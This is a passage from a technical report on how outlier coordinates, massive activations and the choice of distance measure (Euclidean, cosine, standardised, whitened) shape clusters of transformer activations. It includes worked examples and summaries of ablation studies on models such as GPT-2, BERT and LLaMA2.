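| 10 for "cat" and "July", 2 for "dog" | 0.93 | 0.99 | "July" |
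| 10 for all three, "dog" lengthened to (8, 6) | 0.76 | 0.99 | "July" |

In the second row, everything looks alike but the order stays the same. In the third row, "cat" and "July" share a high value, perhaps because each comes first in its sentence. That value outweighs their meaning.

The last row qualifies the explanation, because a constant coordinate preserves the order of the cosines only if the rest of each vector has about the same length. When the lengths differ, short vectors lie closer to the shared direction and look similar to one another whatever they represent. Something like this probably happens in BERT's layer 12. Removing the coordinate with the largest contribution leaves r² at 0.21 for cosine, but removing the coordinate with the largest variance leaves it at 0.99 for Euclidean distance. No single coordinate varies enough to change the Euclidean distances much, so the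 change in the cosines must come mainly from the offset.

Some coordinates have a large mean and also vary widely. XLNet's top coordinate in layer 12 averages 180, while the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the top coordinate were constant at 180, the expected cosine would be about 0.99. The measured value is 0.88, so the coordinate must also vary widely.

### Position, punctuation and frequency

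To see what the rogue dimensions encode, Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of each layer's highest-variance coordinate for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. The values often formed two separate groups, one of them for tokens at the start of the input (position 0) or for full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The figures for RoBERTa were similar.

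A clustering algorithm tends to give such tokens their own cluster. If the researchers fed GPT-2 one sentence at a time, that cluster would contain words like "The", "In" and "However", and an annotator could easily label it "sentence openers". If they fed it text in fixed blocks, the cluster would contain whatever word started each block. Researchers can detect such a cluster by moving the block boundaries a few tokens and rerunning the model, because the cluster's members will change.

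Token frequency is harder to spot. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) correlated the size of BERT's two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data. Both correlations were much higher than those for random coordinates, peaking in the early layers for 308 and the middle layers for 381. Leaving out the special tokens that BERT adds to every input didn't change the overall trend. A coordinate like this could split one concept into two clusters, with common words like "dog" and "horse" in one and rare words like "tapir" and "ocelot" in the other. To save memory, Dalvi and colleagues dropped words that occurred more than ten times, which probably also reduced this problem in their clusters.

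To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three versions of BERT-medium, a smaller BERT, from the same starting weights. The first was trained on ordinary text with a separator token after every sentence. Removing its most damaging outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79.6% to 66.9%. For the second, they replaced many common tokens with rare ones, and removing the most damaging outlier lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%. This supports a causal role for frequency, although the altered text also made the model worse overall, a confounder they acknowledge. Their claim that the separator token's frequency contributes is weaker, because when they cut the number of separators roughly tenfold in the third version, removing the remaining outlier lowered accuracy even more, from 79.2% to 47.4%.

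A rival explanation attributes the outliers to position. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, Luo and co-workers trained RoBERTa models with and without positional embeddings, the vectors that mark where a token stands in the input. The model without them had no outliers, but it was also much worse at predicting text. Puccetti and colleagues think both mechanisms may operate, because the two outliers in each model behave so differently.

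In the last layer, rogue dimensions can also reflect the word the model is about to predict. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layers of eight models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 9B and OLMo 2 13B. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half the inputs, and found between 4 and 38 per model. In most of the models, these coordinates pushed the prediction towards very common tokens. When they kept only the 36 outliers of Pythia-12b and set its other 5,084 coordinates to zero, the model predicted "the" for about 31% of the 50,000 inputs, more often than any other token. Most last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so checking one layer doesn't show which coordinates are outliers in another. Clusters of last-layer activations may partly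 reflect how common the next word is likely to be, which an annotator couldn't see from the current token alone.

### Massive activations

Recent work has focused on a more extreme phenomenon. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few single entries can be thousands of times larger than the typical entry. They call these "massive activations", where "activation" means one number in a token's vector, and this report uses the term the same way. They loosely define a massive activation as an entry whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

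In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median entry is 0.2. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token, but Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer and stay almost constant until the last few layers. Rogue dimensions, by contrast, usually have large values for most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 rogue dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none had massive activations.

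A few massive activations can distort the variance of a whole sample. Suppose a researcher feeds LLaMA2-7B inputs of 128 tokens, and only the first token of each has massive activations, in two coordinates that average 2,557 and −1,507. If the entries in the other 4,094 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the two massive coordinates hold about 98% of the total variance, although 127 of every 128 tokens have ordinary values in them. They add less than 0.0001 to the expected cosine, because so few random pairs consist of two first tokens. Ranking coordinates by their contribution to cosine would therefore miss these two, so it makes sense to rank by variance too.

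Removing coordinates one at a time can also mislead. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the highest-variance coordinate left the Euclidean r² at 0.99, but removing three lowered it to 0.002. Several coordinates probably mark the same tokens, so any one is redundant while the others remain. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists three massive coordinates for GPT-2 (138, 378 and 447).

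*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks add these extreme values to the running total that passes from layer to layer, and blocks near the end largely cancel them by adding nearly equal values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the values enter at layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers, so almost any middle layer a researcher might cluster contains them.

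The source is usually a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For the affected coordinates, its output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where h is the block's rescaled input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Only a token that points strongly along s triggers the extreme values. The affected coordinates have nearly the same s, which is why they all become large together and in almost fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger further, to a single input coordinate whose position is fixed for each model.

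The values sit on single coordinates rather than on diagonal directions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that earlier work attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The 2025 paper *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B prevented both. The token's activation vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of reaching about 100 times their length. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that changing how a model normalises its inputs can suppress massive activations and leave the sinks in place. Models that Sun, Chen and colleagues trained with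 explicit attention biases developed no massive activations. A new model may therefore have none, depending on its design.

### Do models need their rogue dimensions?

Timkey and van Schijndel argued that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity are not the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions made almost no difference. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by setting outlier coordinates to zero in every layer.

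| Study | Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel | One coordinate to zero, final layer | GPT-2, XLNet | Almost no change in predictions |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Two coordinates to zero, all layers | BERT-base | Loss rises from 2.30 to 4.53 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Two coordinates to zero, all layers | XLNet | Loss rises from 5.2 to 8.4 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | One coordinate to zero, all layers | GPT-2 | Loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 |
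| Macocco and colleagues | 36 coordinates to zero, last layer | Pythia-12b | Accuracy falls from 43.0% to 34.3% |
| Macocco and colleagues | Four coordinates to zero, last layer | OPT-13b | Accuracy falls from 42.7% to 42.5% |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Massive activations to zero, layer 2 | LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity rises from 5.47 to infinity |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Massive activations to their mean, layer 2 | LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity stays at 5.47 |

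The results conflict most for XLNet, and the choice of layer probably explains most of the disagreement. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers in the last layer alone, the model still worked, because a change there affects only the final prediction. The damage grew as they included earlier layers, where a change affects every later computation.

The effect of removing coordinates also depends on the model and on how many are removed. Macocco and colleagues found that removing coordinates from the last layer caused large losses in six of their eight models, so removal isn't always safe even there. In Kovaleva and colleagues' test, disabling one coordinate did GPT-2 little harm, but disabling six raised its perplexity more than 300-fold.

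The replacement value may matter most for clustering. Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average and its differences between tokens, while setting it to its mean removes only the differences. For massive activations, the model works without the differences but not without the average. Euclidean clustering depends only on the differences, so damage to the model from zeroing a coordinate is poor evidence that the coordinate separates concepts. None of the studies in the table tested mean replacement on ordinary rogue dimensions, which would be more useful here than zeroing them.

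Kovaleva and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can make up for most of the damage. Disabling both outliers in an already fine-tuned BERT lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. When they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, scores fell by at most 2.9 points. The remaining coordinates evidently hold enough information for the tasks, but the model had learned to rely on the outliers.

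The best evidence that rogue dimensions carry meaning comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff's *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023). They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then tried to predict the answer by applying a single threshold to the highest-variance coordinate. For GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. For BERT, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, although another of its outlier coordinates nearly matched the full model on one task. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Rudman and Eickhoff found that fine-tuning three models to be less isotropic improved their results on most of nine tasks.

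These results don't contradict Timkey and van Schijndel's, because a coordinate can encode the answer even if other coordinates do too. They also come from fine-tuned models, in which training for a yes-or-no task may have caused a coordinate that previously encoded something else to encode the answer. A researcher clustering a fine-tuned GPT-2 should check whether the rogue dimension separates the task's labels before standardising or removing it. In a model without fine-tuning, a cluster that depends on one coordinate is more likely to reflect position, punctuation or frequency.

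## Why the three distances split the same activations differently

The three distances weight the same differences between activations differently, so a rogue dimension can determine a Euclidean partition but barely affect a cosine one. Squared Euclidean distance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. When the activations lie close to a large mean, cosine distance does almost the same but ignores variation along the mean direction. Whitened distance gives every principal direction equal weight.

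### Euclidean and whitened distance

Take two activations x and y drawn independently from the same data, and write σᵢ² for the variance of coordinate i. The difference xᵢ − yᵢ has mean 0 and variance 2σᵢ², so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2\sum_i\sigma_i^2$$

The mean cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so each coordinate's share of the average squared distance equals its share of the total variance. Rogue-dimension dominance, the largest share of the variance in any one coordinate, is therefore also the largest share of the average squared distance from any one coordinate. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured this dominance for 19 models that turn a sentence into one vector. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates had 41% of the variance.

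This share understates the coordinate's influence on which pairs are close. That influence depends on how much the coordinate's contribution varies from pair to pair, because adding the same amount to every squared distance wouldn't change the ranking. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the contribution (xᵢ − yᵢ)² has variance 8σᵢ⁴, so a coordinate with 10 times the variance of another adds 100 times as much variation. Suppose one coordinate has 41% of the variance, the other 767 share the rest equally, and none are correlated. The large coordinate then accounts for 99.7% of the variation in squared distances. Real coordinates are correlated, so GPT-2's figure will differ, but a coordinate can still control the ranking with less than half of the variance.

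For whitened distance, write Δₖ for the difference between x and y along the k-th principal direction and λₖ for the variance along it. Then

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\sum_k\Delta_k^2,\qquad d_M(x,y)^2=\sum_k\frac{\Delta_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The average of Δₖ² is 2λₖ, so each term Δₖ²/λₖ in the whitened sum averages 2. In gpt-oss-20b, each of the 2,880 principal directions would therefore contribute 1/2,880 of the average sum, including directions along which the activations hardly vary. In the plane, points at equal Euclidean distance from a centre form a circle, while points at equal whitened distance form an ellipse, longest in the direction where the data vary most. *A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) uses this ellipse to find outliers that a circle of radius 10 would miss.

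*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) gives an example of how much the weighting can matter. The study covered 21 base models and sentences in ten languages. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, two of the 4,096 principal directions held at least 98% of the variance. In most of the model's middle layers, a classifier given only those directions identified the language no better than chance, while one given only the remaining directions was right 96–99% of the time. Euclidean clusters in those layers would depend almost entirely on two directions with no usable information about language. Whitening would reduce their combined weight to two parts in 4,096, but it would also raise the weight of thousands of directions that may be mostly noise.

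### Cosine and the length of vectors

Squared Euclidean distance splits into a part for length and a part for angle:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=(\lVert x\rVert-\lVert y\rVert)^2+2\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert\,(1-\cos(x,y))$$

For unit vectors, the first part is zero and only the angle counts, which is why the two measures then agree about neighbours.

Euclidean and cosine distance are equivalent for comparing activations scaled to unit length, but not for comparing an activation with a k-means centre. The centre is an average of unit vectors, so its length is less than 1, and it gets shorter as the cluster becomes more scattered. Suppose a tight cluster has a centre of length 0.95 and a loose one has a centre of length 0.5. If a unit vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the tight centre and 0.5 with the loose one, spherical k-means assigns it to the tight cluster. Ordinary k-means assigns it to the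 loose cluster, because its squared Euclidean distance is 0.7625 to the tight centre and 0.75 to the loose one. Scaling to unit length therefore makes k-means similar to spherical k-means, but tokens near a border can still change clusters.

On BERT, cosine clearly beat Euclidean distance for phrase averages but not for single words. The length term might help explain this. Averaging several words cancels some of their differences, so phrases with more words tend to have shorter vectors. But averaging can't be the only reason, because the gap didn't appear when Yunus and colleagues tested SenseBERT, a version of BERT trained to predict word categories as well as words. Its phrase averages scored 0.613 with Euclidean distance and 0.609 with cosine.

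### Cosine near a large mean

Let μ be the mean activation and m its length. Split each activation into a part along the mean and a part perpendicular to it. If x lies a distance p beyond μ in the mean's direction and has perpendicular part x⊥, then

$$x=(m+p)\,\frac{\mu}{m}+x_\perp$$

and similarly for y, with q in place of p. The angle between x and the mean has tangent ‖x⊥‖/(m + p). If p and x⊥ are both small compared with m, this is about ‖x⊥‖/m. By the same reasoning, the angle θ between x and y is about ‖x⊥ − y⊥‖/m. For small angles 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so

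$$1-\cos(x,y)\approx\frac{\lVert x_\perp-y_\perp\rVert^2}{2m^2}$$

The denominator is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For activations near a large mean, cosine distance therefore ranks pairs by their squared Euclidean distance after removing the mean's direction.

If little of the variance lies along the mean, cosine and Euclidean distance should give similar partitions, however high the average cosine is. If most of it does, they can give opposite ones. The share of the total variance along the mean is

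$$\frac{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu}{m^2\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

and computing it requires only the mean and the covariance matrix.

### One data set, five measures

Four invented activations with five coordinates each are enough to produce the disagreement:

- a = (110, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- b = (110, −1, −1, −1, −1)
- c = (90, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- d = (90, −1, −1, −1, −1)

Suppose the activations a, b, c and d belong to the tokens "dog", "chair", "tapir" and "ottoman", in that order. The first coordinate is higher for common words, and the other four are positive for animals and negative for furniture. There are two natural ways to form two clusters. Grouping a with b and c with d separates common words from rare ones, while grouping a with c and b with d separates animals from furniture.

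Activations a and b differ by 2 in each of four coordinates, so their squared Euclidean distance is 4 × 2² = 16. Activations a and c differ only in the first coordinate, by 20, so their squared distance is 400. Clustering by Euclidean distance therefore separates common words from rare words.

With cosine on the raw activations, a is closer to c than to b, so the clusters are now animals and furniture. The dot product of a and b is 12,100 − 4 = 12,096, and each has a squared length of 12,104, so their cosine is 12,096/12,104 = 0.99934. For a and c, the dot product is 9,904 and the product of the lengths is about 9,904.08, so the cosine is 0.99999.

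The mean of the four activations is (100, 0, 0, 0, 0). After centring, a becomes (10, 1, 1, 1, 1), b becomes (10, −1, −1, −1, −1), and c becomes (−10, 1, 1, 1, 1), each with a squared length of 104. The cosine between a and b is now 96/104 = 0.92, and the cosine between a and c is −0.92, so the clusters are again common words and rare words.

The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1. Standardisation turns a into (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), b into (1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and c into (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance is 16 between a and b but only 4 between a and c, so the clusters are animals and furniture again.

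Whitening also accounts for the correlations. The last four coordinates always move together, so all their variation lies along one principal direction, (0, 1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The activations have values of 2 or −2 along it, with a variance of 4. The first coordinate is the other principal direction, with a variance of 100. The remaining three directions have no variance, so whitening has to leave them out. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a = (1, 1), b = (1, −1), c = (−1, 1) and d = (−1, −1). The squared distance from a to both b and c is 4, so the two partitions are equally good.

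| Measure | a and b | c and d | a and c | a and d | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 16 | 16 | 400 | 416 | ab, cd |
| Cosine | 0.99934 | 0.99901 | 0.99999 | 0.99918 | ac, bd |
| Cosine after centring | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −1 | ab, cd |
| Squared Euclidean distance after standardisation | 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | ac, bd |
| Squared whitened distance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | tie |

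The pair (b, d) has the same values as (a, c), and (b, c) has the same values as (a, d).

The two partitions have an ARI of −0.5, which is worse than chance, because no pair of tokens shares a cluster in both. The distances can also be compared before any clustering. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting how often two representations agree on whether one point is nearer to a second point than to a third. Unrelated representations are expected to agree half the time, if ties are negligible. Raw cosine and Euclidean distance agree on 6 of the 12 comparisons here, although both are computed from the same 20 numbers.

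Raw cosine separates the animals from the furniture even though all the raw cosines exceed 0.999. Clustering uses the order of the similarities, which can be useful even when all the values are close to 1. But in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so all of these cosines would round to 1. Computing them in 32 bits avoids this.

Centring makes cosine distance more sensitive to the first coordinate, which points along the mean and holds 96% of the variance (100 of 104). Differences in this coordinate have little effect on raw cosine because the data lie so far from the origin. Centring moves the origin into the middle of the data, where a difference of 20 in that coordinate becomes a difference in direction. Centring doesn't change any variance, so a high-variance coordinate can still dominate afterwards. Timkey and van Schijndel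 observed this in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still drove the variation in cosine after centring.

Standardisation counts the animal-furniture difference four times, once for each coordinate that repeats it, while whitening counts it once because those coordinates are perfectly correlated. If each pair of them instead had correlation r in a larger data set, the whitened squared distance between a and b would be 16/(1 + 3r). This equals 16 for r = 0 (the same as after standardisation), 6.4 for r = 0.5 and 4 for r = 1. The squared distance between a and c would stay at 4 if the first coordinate were uncorrelated with the rest, so whitening would favour the split into animals and furniture for any r between 0 and 1.

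The geometry can't show whether the animal-furniture partition is the correct one. If the first coordinate distinguished animals from furniture and the other four all marked punctuation, Euclidean distance would produce the animal-furniture partition from the same numbers. Four coordinates that repeat one difference may be good evidence for a concept, or they may all record the same irrelevant difference.

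### Where the approximation fails

The approximation requires deviations that are small compared with the mean. When the activations have similar lengths, an expected cosine of C implies a typical deviation of about √(1/C − 1) times the length of the mean. The approximation works well at C = 0.99, where this is 10%, but is no longer reliable at C = 0.6, the level in GPT-2's middle layers, where it is 82%.

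Even with a high average cosine, a large spread along the mean causes errors. A more exact formula is

$$1-\cos(x,y)\approx\frac12\left\lVert\frac{x_\perp}{m+p}-\frac{y_\perp}{m+q}\right\rVert^2$$

so the farther an activation lies along the mean, the more its perpendicular part shrinks. In the example, the simple formula gives 0.0008 for both a, b and c, d. The true values are 0.00066 and 0.00099, because the first pair lies at 110 and the second at 90. Pairs of common words would look more alike than pairs of rare words with the same difference in meaning. The simple formula also gives exactly 0 for a and c, although their cosine distance is about 0.000008. Such small errors matter only when two perpendicular parts are nearly equal, but nearest neighbours are exactly the pairs for which that happens.

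Massive activations break the approximation in another way, because they can pull the mean away from all the tokens. In the LLaMA2-7B sample discussed earlier, only the first of every 128 tokens has massive activations, in two coordinates. If the ordinary tokens have values near 0 in those coordinates and no shared offset elsewhere, the mean is about 20 and −12 there and has a length of about 23. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token the same offset, which raises the average cosine between two ordinary tokens from about 0 to about 0.34. Centring then creates the kind of anisotropy it is supposed to remove. Removing the first tokens before computing the mean prevents this.

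### High average cosine and useful neighbours

The derivation gives little reason to think that a high average cosine means cosine has stopped working, though researchers often read it that way. Measurements on real models are mostly consistent with this. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but 98% of the variance was spread over 3,477 principal directions in a middle layer of OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. The offset looked the same in both models, but the elongation differed greatly.

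They also used cosine to find each token's five nearest neighbours. Their interlingual local overlap score is higher when more tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages and when those neighbours cover more of the ten languages. It was 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English. Across the 21 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well a model fine-tuned on tasks in English did the same tasks in other languages. Cosine must therefore still have distinguished tokens, because otherwise the score could not have predicted this performance.

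Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average, so the reversal it causes in the four-activation example seems uncommon in these models, at least on a scale that affects the mixing of languages. But the score is a coarse check. If centring replaced a token's French neighbour with an unrelated French word, the score would stay the same, even though the token might well move to another cluster.

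Parupudi's comparison suggests that variance is a more useful warning sign than the average cosine. He scored pairs of sentences with cosine and 18 other formulas on seven labelled data sets, and recorded for each model how far the best alternative beat cosine. This gain had a linear correlation of 0.95 with rogue-dimension dominance and 0.69 with the average cosine. The first figure falls to 0.91 without GPT-2, which is an extreme case. The gap between the two measures is also smaller when he correlates ranks. He used whole-sentence vectors, which may behave differently from the activations of single tokens.

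The better explanation for cosine's poor results when one direction dominates is that the dominant coordinate determines how the pairs are ranked. He argues instead that almost every pair has a cosine near 1, so cosine can't tell the pairs apart. But he scored the formulas by rank correlation, which doesn't depend on how close together the values are. The ranking explanation also fits his finding that Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine (by 0.006) on the nine models with the highest dominance. Both measures weight coordinates by their variance, so replacing one with the other doesn't help when the dominant coordinate is the problem.

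### Changes that leave a partition unaltered

The distances also differ in which changes to the activations affect them. The table applies when the researcher recomputes the mean, standard deviations and covariance after each change, and the algorithm finds the best partition both before and after the change.

| Change | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine after centring | Euclidean after standardisation | Whitened |
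|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to all activations | Same | Can change | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate all activations | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Multiply all activations by one positive number | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply each activation by its own positive number | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply each coordinate by its own positive number | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |
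| Apply any invertible linear map | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |

Most of the entries follow from the formulas. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, points out that multiplying all vectors by one number preserves their angles and multiplies every Euclidean distance by that number. Soares and colleagues show that shifts and rotations also preserve the order of distances. Cosine is not invariant to shifts, but centring makes it so. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that subtracting the mean makes any similarity measure invariant to shifts. This mean is the average activation over all tokens. Pearson correlation between two activations instead subtracts each vector's own average entry, which does not remove the offset. In Parupudi's tests, Pearson correlation ranked sentence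 pairs almost exactly as cosine did.

Standardisation is the only measure in the table whose result can change when the activations are rotated. It works on rogue dimensions because each lies on a single coordinate. In the rotated four-coordinate cloud from the comparison of anisotropy measures, standardisation divides every coordinate by the same number and leaves the Euclidean partition unchanged. Whitening would equalise the variance across all directions, including the dominant diagonal one.

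Researchers who compare the representations of different networks disagree about which of these changes a good measure should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure should ignore rotations and multiplication of everything by one number, but not all invertible linear maps, because such maps are not all equivalent, either intuitively or in the way networks learn. The survey reports the opposing argument that the next linear layer could undo any invertible map, leaving the network's behavior unchanged.

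The same survey describes a drawback of ignoring all invertible maps that also applies to clustering. When there are more dimensions than examples, all full-rank representations count as equivalent. Whitening 2,000 activations in 2,880 dimensions would therefore normally put them all exactly the same distance apart, whatever the tokens were, so every partition into clusters of given sizes would be equally good. The four activations in the example are an exception only because they vary in just two directions.

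Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a block, so the block's input doesn't depend on the activation's original length. This favours cosine over raw Euclidean distance, but it doesn't settle the choice, because the same step then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change cosines. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate of each by 10 gives them a cosine of 0.98.

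Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied recommender systems that predict a rating from the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 in all the item vectors and dividing it by 10 in all the user vectors leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the cosines between items. In a reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) concludes that a distance is meaningful if and only if training rules out the changes that would alter it, and that scaling the vectors to unit length after training doesn't fix this. The "only if" seems too strong. Holmström and colleagues tested models that were not trained to make cosine meaningful in their middle layers, yet cosine neighbours there predicted how well the models transferred between languages. When training doesn't fix the scale of the coordinates, cosine isn't guaranteed to work, so tests on labelled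 data matter more.

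## Centring, rescaling and removing directions before clustering

Researchers can limit the influence of an offset or a rogue dimension by changing the activations or by switching to a distance that large coordinates affect less. The simplest corrections need neither labels nor training. Mean-centring changes the least and leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, while replacing coordinates with their ranks discards their size. Each correction can remove a concept along with the noise.

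### Centring and unit length

Mean-centring subtracts the average activation μ from every activation:

$$x'=x-\mu$$

Centring removes the offset without changing the shape of the activation cloud, so it affects only cosine distance. It can fail, as in the previous section's example, when a high-variance coordinate along the mean dominates cosine distance once the offset is gone.

Centring can also break up a large cluster. Suppose 90% of the activations in a plane surround (10, 0), the other 10% surround (10, 10), and both clusters have a standard deviation of 2 along each axis. The clusters are 45 degrees apart as seen from the origin, so cosine distance separates them well. The mean is (10, 1), so centring moves the large cluster to (0, −1) and the small one to (0, 9). The large cluster now surrounds the origin, so its members point in every direction, and about 31% of them lie on the same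 side of the origin as the small cluster. This can happen to any concept that makes up most of a sample.

The sample used to compute the mean also matters. Centring activations from computer code and news text separately removes the average difference between them. If that difference is part of what the researcher wants to study, the researcher needs to subtract the same mean from both sets.

Unit-length normalisation divides each activation by its length:

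$$x'=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Scaling each vector to unit length preserves its direction, so cosine stays the same. It fails when a rogue dimension determines the length. In XLNet's layer 12, the top coordinate averages 180, and the other 767 together have a length of about 21, which scaling reduces to 0.12. For a token whose top coordinate is only 90, the same 767 coordinates would have a scaled length of 0.23. Scaling therefore makes all the other coordinates vary with the rogue dimension. Deleting that dimension afterwards doesn't undo this, so it has to be removed before scaling.

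### The order of the two steps

Centring activations before normalising them can give a different partition from normalising them first. For example, the activations a = (2, 1), b = (10, 5), c = (2, −1) and d = (10, −5) have two directions and two lengths, with b five times a and d five times c.

| Treatment | Cosine of a and b | Cosine of a and c | Cosine of b and d | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
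| None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | ab, cd |
| Normalise, then centre | 1 | −1 | −1 | ab, cd |
| Centre, then normalise | −0.42 | 0.88 | −0.22 | ac, bd |

Normalising first makes a and b identical, and they stay identical after centring. Centring first subtracts the mean, (6, 0), which puts the short vectors on one side of the origin and the long ones on the other. This turns differences in length into differences in direction, which normalising afterwards can't remove.

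Researchers who align the word vectors of different languages have studied centring and length normalisation most. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) normalises, centres and normalises again, so that the vectors end with length 1. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (2019) points out that normalising can move the mean and centring can change the lengths, so each step can undo the other. Its method, Iterative Normalization, repeats both steps until the vectors have zero mean and equal length. Five rounds gave more accurate word translation than one round or no treatment.

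*Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) notes that cosine already applies length normalisation, so normalising after centring doesn't change the clusters found by cosine, but normalising before centring can. Describing the activations only as "centred and normalised" in a methods section leaves out the order.

### Standardisation

Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

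$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardising gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, so no single coordinate can dominate Euclidean distance through its scale. It does not remove correlations between coordinates, so the activations can still be elongated along directions that combine many coordinates.

Standardisation rescales a coordinate in the same way whether it varies because of noise or because it separates concepts. Suppose two equally large clusters are centred at −10 and 10 on one coordinate and don't differ on 100 others, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. The squared distance between the cluster centres is 400, while the average between two members of the same cluster is 202, so the clusters are easy to find. Over the whole sample, the useful coordinate has a standard deviation of about 10. Standardisation therefore reduces the squared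 distance between the centres to about 4, but leaves the average between two members of the same cluster at about 200. k-means would probably miss the clusters. Standardisation also amplifies the noise in a nearly constant coordinate, because dividing by its tiny standard deviation gives it the same weight as every other coordinate.

### How a few extreme tokens distort the estimates

All these corrections except normalisation use statistics from the whole sample, which a few tokens can dominate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the activations of the massive token can be hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those of other tokens. In the LLaMA2-7B sample from earlier sections, only the first of every 128 tokens has massive activations, but centring still gave the ordinary tokens a false offset.

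The effect on the standard deviation has a simple form. If a share p of the tokens has the value M in some coordinate and the rest have values near 0, then

$$\sigma\approx M\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose a fraction p = 1/128 of tokens have a massive activation of 2,557, the average that Sun and colleagues measured for the largest one in LLaMA2-7B. The coordinate's standard deviation is then about 225, although it might be only 0.5 among ordinary tokens. Dividing by 225 instead of 0.5 makes the differences between ordinary tokens about 450 times smaller, so in practice the coordinate no longer helps to tell them apart.

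That is a small loss, because it affects only two of the 4,096 coordinates. In those two, the first tokens are 11.3 standard deviations from the mean however large M is, because M cancels. Together they add about 258 to the squared distance between a first token and an ordinary one, compared with about 8,200 from all the other coordinates. The false offset also nearly disappears. Standardisation therefore works much better than centring when there are massive activations.

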